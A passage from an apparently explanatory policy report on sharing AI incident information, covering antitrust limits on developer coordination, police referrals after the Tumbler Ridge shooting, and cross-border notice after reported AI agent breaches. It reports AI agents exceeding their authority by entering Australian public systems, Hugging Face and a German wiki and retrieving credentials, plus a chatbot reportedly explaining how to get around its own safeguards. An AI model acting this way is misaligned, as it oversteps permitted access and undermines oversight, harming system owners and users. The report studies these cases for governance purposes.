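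The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that receive the working text. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n organisations, or about 10% for 10 organisations and 63% for 100. Microsoft runs a programme that gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its software. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member for breaking its confidentiality agreement after attack code from the programme appeared online. It is therefore sensible to send the dangerous version to very few recipients and the protective instructions to everyone.

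An embargo needs an end date, or a slow company can use it to hide a problem indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, and users up to 30 more to install the fix, before it publishes the details. In 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of telling the maker, which product has a flaw and when the deadline falls. A body that shares information about AI risks could copy this, though naming the product shows attackers where to look. If a dangerous capability can't be repaired, the deadline should trigger an outside review of whether to keep the details secret, rather than automatic publication.

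Redaction is probably becoming less reliable. Skilled attackers have long identified flaws by comparing software before and after a repair, and models that are good at hacking make this easier. A redacted report may therefore now protect a secret for days instead of months. Redacting too much can also leave other companies unable to check their own products for the same flaw, as with EchoLeak.

### When rivals may talk

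American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the most harmful kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others, including most exchanges of information, under the "rule of reason", which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. An exchange becomes risky if it reveals prices, costs or business plans, or helps rivals compete less.

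| What one developer tells its rivals | Antitrust risk | A safer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A setting in a shared testing tool lets agents escape | Low | Usually none needed |
| It has found a fault and will delay its next model until March | Higher, because a launch date is a commercial plan | Describe the fault and leave out the date |
| All of them should delay their next models until they fix the fault | Highest, because they would be agreeing to limit what customers can buy | Decide separately, or ask the government to set a rule for everyone |

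An agreement between companies to delay may violate antitrust law even if their motives are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can also deter lawful sharing. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) explains that in-house lawyers can't easily let researchers phone their counterparts at other companies, because each exchange may need its own legal analysis. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, and their formal opinions on particular plans often take months. Meserole testified that the Frontier Model Forum's members had been cautious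 even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

That article recommends a bill that its writers had advised on, and they had also developed a legislative proposal of their own. Its best example also concerns distillation, where the companies' commercial interests are strongest. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without an AI exemption, so antitrust law evidently doesn't stop large developers with good lawyers from exchanging ordinary safety warnings. It may be a bigger obstacle for start-ups.

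### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay urging developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He asked the government to mediate discussions between developers, or at least to allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

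Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

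Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, because courts usually require more than similar statements from rivals. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous, because US law triples the damages that a successful antitrust plaintiff receives. The suit challenges an alleged agreement to slow down, not the exchange of incident reports, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to avoid both.

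Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the work was already under way. Altman is right if the companies share only warnings and test methods, but Amodei has the stronger case for a waiver if they start discussing how fast to develop AI.

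The Trump administration was unsympathetic to AI companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted their sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics outside government agreed, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

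### Guidance or a new law

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred regulating AI developers directly, and at least one would have accepted an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber did not name the experts or report how many held each view. Because it asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, the answers provide little evidence about whether companies need protection to warn one another about a jailbreak.

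Federal agencies can issue guidance quickly and correct it easily, but it covers only what they themselves will do. The subscribers or a state could still have sued. Congress faced a similar problem after the agencies issued reassuring guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and it wrote antitrust protection into the 2015 Act.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would do the same for AI. It would cover foreign theft and distillation of models, help with weapons, serious disruption of infrastructure and loss of human control over an AI system, among other risks. Companies could exchange information or assistance on these risks if they acted in good faith and had no other substantial purpose. Recipients would need internal controls to stop their staff using the information for anything else. If sued, companies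 would have to prove that they had met the conditions.

The bill would also let companies agree to delay developing or releasing a model if they first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and how far the restriction went. The department could go to court to stop a delay likely to increase the overall risk. The notices would be secret, so customers might never learn that rivals had agreed to hold back a product.

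Congress should decide separately whether to protect shared warnings and whether to protect agreed delays. Protecting warnings does consumers little harm, since nobody benefits from each company discovering the same escape route for itself. Agreed delays might prevent a disaster, but they might also protect the leading companies from competition, and the companies alone would have most of the evidence. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

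### What happens to users' conversations

Most incident reports don't need to identify anyone who used the model. A developer can delete names and account details, quote only the relevant lines and keep the full log in case an investigator needs it. Companies tracking the same malicious group can also exchange "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. The same text produces the same code, so two companies can find matching prompts without showing each other the words. This protects privacy well but misses many similar prompts, because changing one letter changes the code. Someone could also recover a short or common prompt by guessing it and checking the hash.

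None of this works when the purpose of sharing is to identify a dangerous user. OpenAI explained its process in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*. When a conversation suggests that a user plans to harm others, software sends it to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, OpenAI may tell the police. At that time, it did not report users who were at risk of harming only themselves, because it wanted to respect their privacy.

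In 2025, Anthropic's privacy policy was broader and vaguer. It allowed disclosure of personal data if the company determined this was necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. The danger didn't have to be imminent, but the policy didn't commit Anthropic to telling anyone. Users could learn from either policy that a referral was possible, but not what would trigger one.

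Privacy law helps explain why companies look for an emergency before sharing users' data with the government. The US Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers give the government the contents of messages if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Canada's privacy law for businesses has an exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. A company that reports a vaguer concern has less legal protection.

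### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the victims were the attacker's mother and half-brother, five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The attacker was found dead at the school.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and people then reviewed it for what the company called "furtherance of violent activities". According to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, the conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided against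 it.

Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* quotes OpenAI as saying that the threshold at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI over another death, also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

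Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's head of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not identified credible and imminent planning in June 2025, but that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it now. The company had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. Reviewers could now refer someone who had not mentioned a target, a method or a time, and mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases. O'Leary did not mention any new review of accounts that OpenAI had already banned. Rechecking them would be an obvious step whenever a company lowers its threshold, and in this case it might have led OpenAI to refer the June account to the police before February.

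The ban had also failed. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. O'Leary promised to improve that system, periodically review the company's automated detection thresholds and set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

More came out in the autumn. The journalist Mark Follman obtained some of the conversations, in which the chatbot allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026) reports that the chatbot also told the attacker how to get around its safeguards. The reviewers' decision is very hard to defend if they could see these exchanges in June 2025,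 but if the exchanges came from the second account, the worse failure was letting the attacker back in.

*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police. Nobody can say whether a warning would have prevented the shooting, because officers might have visited in June, found no grounds to act and closed the file.

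### Where to set the threshold

The best argument for a lower threshold is that a company sees only what someone types. Police may know that there are guns in the person's house, or that a school has complained about them. With that information, a conversation that looks like dark fiction to a reviewer could help police recognize a real threat. A threshold that requires a stated target and date also misses people who plan carefully and reveal little.

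But very few people who write about violence go on to commit it. Take an invented service with 100 million users, 20 of whom will attack someone in the coming year after discussing it with the chatbot:

| Threshold | Future attackers referred | Other people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 100 |
| Flexible | 10 | 4,900 |

The flexible rule leads to reports on 8 more attackers and 4,800 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 600 such people for each additional attacker. That might be worthwhile if police quietly check their records and close most of the cases. It looks much worse if armed officers arrive at the homes of 600 novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress. Police also have limited time, and thousands of weak tips could cause them to miss the ten that matter.

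People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it could report them. Some would turn to a friend or a doctor, which might be better for them, but others would tell no one. The closest evidence comes from psychotherapy. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn potential victims of violent patients. He estimated that the requirement increased homicides by 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or said less, or because therapists avoided dangerous patients. The figure doesn't transfer to AI, because it comes from one observational study and a chatbot is not a therapist, but the study does show that a duty to warn could lead to deaths as well as prevent them.

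A company has options between staying silent and giving the police a user's whole conversation. It can have a clinician review the case, direct the user to a local crisis service, or first ask the police whether they have related concerns. Companies should also publish how many people they refer to the police and how many of those referrals the police considered useful. A government could use those numbers to set a threshold for referrals, which would be better than basing it on a single terrible case.

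### What better design can and can't fix

Careful design can greatly reduce the risk of sharing a report when the useful details can be separated from the harmful ones. A rival company can fix a testing tool without knowing when another company plans to launch a model, and an investigator can usually follow an agent's actions without knowing the customer's name. The sender can leave out the launch date and the name, so the risk of revealing them is a poor reason to send nothing.

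Sometimes the part of a disclosure that makes it useful also makes it harmful. Testers need a biological jailbreak to check a defence against it. Developers that agree to slow down for safety are also agreeing to compete less, however carefully their lawyers word the agreement. A message that would alarm the police may be what a frightened person most needed to say in private. Secure storage, legal notices and expert reviewers can reduce the harm from these choices, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept and who should bear it. Legislatures and privacy regulators should make that decision for police referrals, because a company's review team isn't accountable to the users it reports or to the people those users might hurt.

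## Who should be told when an incident crosses borders

An AI agent can reach a server in any country, but reporting laws usually require reports to go to a recipient in the country or state that passed them. In June 2026 OpenAI's models accessed the systems of four Australian public bodies in ways the company had not authorised, and no law clearly required OpenAI to notify any of them. The company could have reported the incident to its own government, to Australia's, or to an international body if one had existed.

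### Three possible recipients

If a developer tells its own government, that government can question the company's staff and pass the news on through diplomats and security agencies who already know whom to call abroad. It can also vouch that a break-in was an accident, which a foreign defence ministry would be unlikely to accept from a company alone. This assurance matters most when an AI agent has entered a military network and the other country might take it for an attack. But the home government may have reasons to wait, for example if its intelligence agency uses the flaw the agent used to break in.

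Direct notice to the affected country is usually faster, and it works even if the two governments barely communicate. In the 2016 experiment on warning network operators, writing to them directly worked better than going through national emergency teams. Policing also has a precedent. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement.

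Knowing whom to contact is difficult. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), two of the four Australian bodies were federal, one belonged to New South Wales and one to Victoria. A developer could keep a phone number for each country's national cyber response team, though not for every public agency in the world.

A shared international channel is most useful when the victims are unknown or spread across many countries. Governments created one for nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, when Sweden's radiation detectors picked up the fallout before the Soviet Union admitted anything. Under a convention agreed later that year, a country that has such an accident must immediately notify any state it may affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Small states gain most from this, because they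 are told whether or not they have influence with the country responsible.

OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* suggests that policymakers start considering international bodies to coordinate on AI risks and security incidents. Such a body could take years to set up, but a developer that knows whose server its agent entered can report the incident without one. It should tell the owner and the national response team in the owner's country the same day, and copy in its own government. If the news could start a military confrontation, the developer's government should deliver it instead, within hours.

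### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the Medicare breach was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised in writing in September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI said it had further restricted its research networks and expanded monitoring. It also promised to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI systems.

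In its first notice, an email of 10 September that Information Age quotes, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In its later September statement, as Gibson reports it, OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia. A victim needs to replace stolen credentials at once, so an early notice should say which findings are provisional and recommend replacing any credentials that might be affected.

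On 10 November Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. Legislation planned for 2027 would require frontier companies operating in Australia to notify the government of incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models and maintain security controls throughout development, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The government's proposed national standards already included mandatory reporting, as cmwlsn's post *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws* (2026) noted on 18 September, around the time the prime minister's office first heard of the breach.

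The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) describes three that affect what a foreign developer would report:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore protections for people who disclose incidents and near misses. The model is Australia's "Limited Use" rule, which restricts how the government can use what a company tells its cyber agencies about an attack.
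- Recommendation 8 is to consider criminal penalties, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm.

Recommendations 4 and 8 could work against each other unless Parliament protects the notice itself and leaves prosecutors to prove the failure from other evidence.

The government at first published only these recommendations. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the full report from the prime minister's department, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials weren't sure how novel this one was, so they did not consider its wider implications early, and a faster email from OpenAI would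 not have fixed that.

### Whether any existing duty applied

None of the main reporting duties would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

| Duty | Who receives the notice | Why it would not have reached Canberra |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | California's emergency office | Nobody was hurt, and the office is in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The harm was probably not serious enough, the model was unreleased, and the recipients are European |
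| US securities law | Investors | It covers listed companies, and only incidents that matter to investors |
| US state breach laws | People whose personal data a breach exposed | OpenAI found no evidence that its model accessed patient records |
| Australia's data breach law | The people affected and the privacy regulator | The duty falls on the organisation holding the data, not on the intruder |

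Lowering the threshold for a reportable incident would therefore not be enough, because even if California had required a report of every escaped agent, the report would still have gone to the state government. California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger comes closest to a cross-border duty, since the authority that a developer must tell could arguably be a foreign police force. If an escaped agent were tampering with ventilators in a Melbourne hospital, the developer might satisfy the rule by calling the Australian police.

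Legislators could close the gap by requiring developers whose agent enters a system in any country to notify the system's owner and the national response team. Australia's plan would do part of this, but only for companies that operate there. It might not cover a foreign start-up with no Australian customers, and it would be hard to enforce against someone abroad running an open model.

### When an incident needs an international response

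Most incidents need only a call to the victim. To pick out those that need several governments to act together, Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight checks, which an official would make in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is it within scope? Military uses, for example, are not.
3. Does it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, or a developer losing control? If so, escalate immediately, without waiting for proof of harm.
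4. Should officials judge it alone or as part of a pattern?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
6. If the harm is below the threshold, do countries still need to cooperate to stop it spreading?
7. Is any of the harm irreversible, with consequences beyond the country where it happened?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a risk that other developers or countries have not dealt with? If so, send an alert.

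The third check exists because whoever first sees such an event may never see its consequences. A developer that discovers its model's weights were stolen won't know what the thief does with them, and by the time another country can prove harm, it may be too late to prevent more.

Whether the Medicare breach would have triggered an immediate international response depends on the definition of "losing control." If the term includes any agent that exceeds its instructions, the breach would have triggered one, and so would each of the hundreds or thousands of escapes that some researchers think possible over that summer. If it means an agent that the developer can't stop, the breach would have gone on to the later checks. The direct harm was minor, but OpenAI's agents had also entered Hugging Face and taken over a German wiki within a few months, which looks like a pattern. The sensible result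 would have been an alert to other governments and developers, not an emergency meeting.

A pattern of incidents is also the hardest trigger to apply. Suppose a rule requires escalation after five similar incidents in 90 days, and twelve occur in that period, two in each of six countries. Each national office would see only two, so none would escalate. The rule works only if the offices pool their reports and describe similar incidents in the same way.

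*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a related paper, tested the eight criteria on ten real and structured incidents involving hacking, weapons, psychological harm and groups of agents. It found that even a well-written trigger doesn't work if definitions or data are missing. Testing ten cases can expose weak rules but not how often those rules would fail in practice.

Definitions are weakest for manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control, and existing severity scales have no adequate categories for the first two. For harms that happen all the time, such as sexual deepfakes, Gomez and Machado want governments to agree on a baseline and on how large an increase should trigger a response. They also warn against thresholds copied from legal texts. An official under time pressure can't readily decide whether an incident infringes EU fundamental rights law, but can check a measurable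 substitute chosen in advance.

The definition of "incident" is disputed. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries discussed serious AI incidents in London at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the law. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, they noted that definitions differ on near misses, deliberate misuse and diffuse harms such as widespread job losses. The report's recommendations include broad definitions, mandatory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary channels for reporting near misses. These recommendations had notable support in the discussion but were not a consensus.

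Missing data is at least as serious a problem. Contracts often prevent a developer and a deployer from seeing each other's records, and investigators frequently can't tell which AI system was involved. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any developer's systems, according to Gomez and Machado, and only intelligence agencies and journalists discovered them. An international channel that accepted reports only from developers would miss such campaigns.

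Public health has a simpler test for the first hours. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if it meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A similar short test for AI would produce more false alarms than eight detailed checks, but officials would be more likely to use it in time.

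### The US-China channel and the G20 plan

The United States and China have the most advanced AI industries. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The public doesn't know who staffs the channel, which incidents qualify, how quickly the other side must answer, whether anyone has used it, or whether a company could send a warning through it.

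The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November did little to clarify this. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement, and officials can't run an incident channel if the two sides remember its purpose differently.

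A technical channel between governments could keep one country from mistaking an AI incident for a state attack. Suppose an American developer's test agent enters a Chinese power company's network. China would see an intrusion from an American address and might assume the NSA was behind it. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends using a prearranged technical channel before anyone publicly assigns blame, so that the two sides can exchange limited evidence and clarify their intentions. The United States could give the time of the intrusion and say when the developer would stop the agent, and China could then check that the traffic stopped at that time. This would show that the American side had control of the agent, but not that the intrusion was an accident.

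The person contacted in the other country also has to answer. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff with standing permission to reply might be more dependable than ministers, who have to consider how taking the call will look.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Australia. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists disclosure of risks and incidents among the compact's subjects, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according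 to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

"Disclosure" could mean a notice to the affected country or only an annual report. G20 declarations also aren't legally binding, so the compact would be more useful if it included tools members could use immediately, such as a list of contacts available day and night and a one-page notice. Chatham House, a British institute on international affairs, recommends preparing tools for particular kinds of AI crisis in advance, so that the response doesn't have to wait for a comprehensive treaty.

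### Secrecy, rivalry and unequal capacity

Intelligence agencies will object that a warning can reveal how they learned of an incident, or hand a rival a new way to attack. The reply is to share only what the recipient needs for containment:

| Send now | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The affected system and the times of access | How an intelligence agency found out |
| What the agent copied, changed or left behind | How the developer trained the model |
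| How to close the way in | Working attack code |
| Whether the agent is still running, and a contact | The model's other capabilities |

This answers most of the objection, but sometimes the containment advice itself reveals what needs to stay secret. If an agent got in through an unknown flaw in software used worldwide, telling one government how to fix the flaw may show it how to attack everyone else who uses the software. In that case, the software's maker should be told first, and the affected country could get temporary advice, such as disconnecting the server, until a repair is ready.

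Rivals may also use a notice for propaganda or send false ones to cause confusion. A written rule that a notice is not an admission of legal liability would help against propaganda, and agreed codes for confirming the sender would help against false notices. Neither measure would make the United States and China trust each other, but both countries want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. That shared interest may be enough to support a narrow channel for incident notices, but probably not the exchange of safety research.

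Countries' unequal capacity to respond to warnings is harder to deal with. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email, even though Australia is rich and has a strong cyber agency. A poorer country may have nobody on duty to receive a warning and little influence over the company that sent it. Australia, by contrast, could complain directly to Altman. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) also links the breach to closer scrutiny of data centre approvals, which AI companies care about.

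The Future Society recommends funding for countries that need to build their own response teams, and systems that let countries exchange reports without having identical laws. It acknowledges in its report that a single global standard is unlikely because countries differ in risk tolerance, institutions and politics. Until those teams exist, a regional centre could receive warnings for several countries and send engineers to help. That would cost far less than giving each country its own round-the-clock office, though some governments won't want a neighbour to learn of their weaknesses first.

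### How to test a channel

Governments could test a channel with fake incidents involving servers in several countries, much as an inspector general could test a national office. In one drill, a developer in California would discover on a Saturday night that its agent had entered systems in three countries, one of which has no national response team. The organisers would measure how long the warning took to reach each server's owner and how long the owner then took to fix the flaw.

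Some drills should start with a victim who, like Hugging Face, doesn't know whose agent broke in. Others should include a forged warning that the recipient ought to reject, and a correction, such as a second message saying that the agent took credentials after all. Even if 20 drills all succeeded, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%, so governments would need to keep running them.

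Officials from different countries could also test the escalation triggers by independently scoring the same reports. If US officials escalated 20 of 30 cases and Australian officials escalated 5, the two governments would need to agree on definitions before the next real incident.
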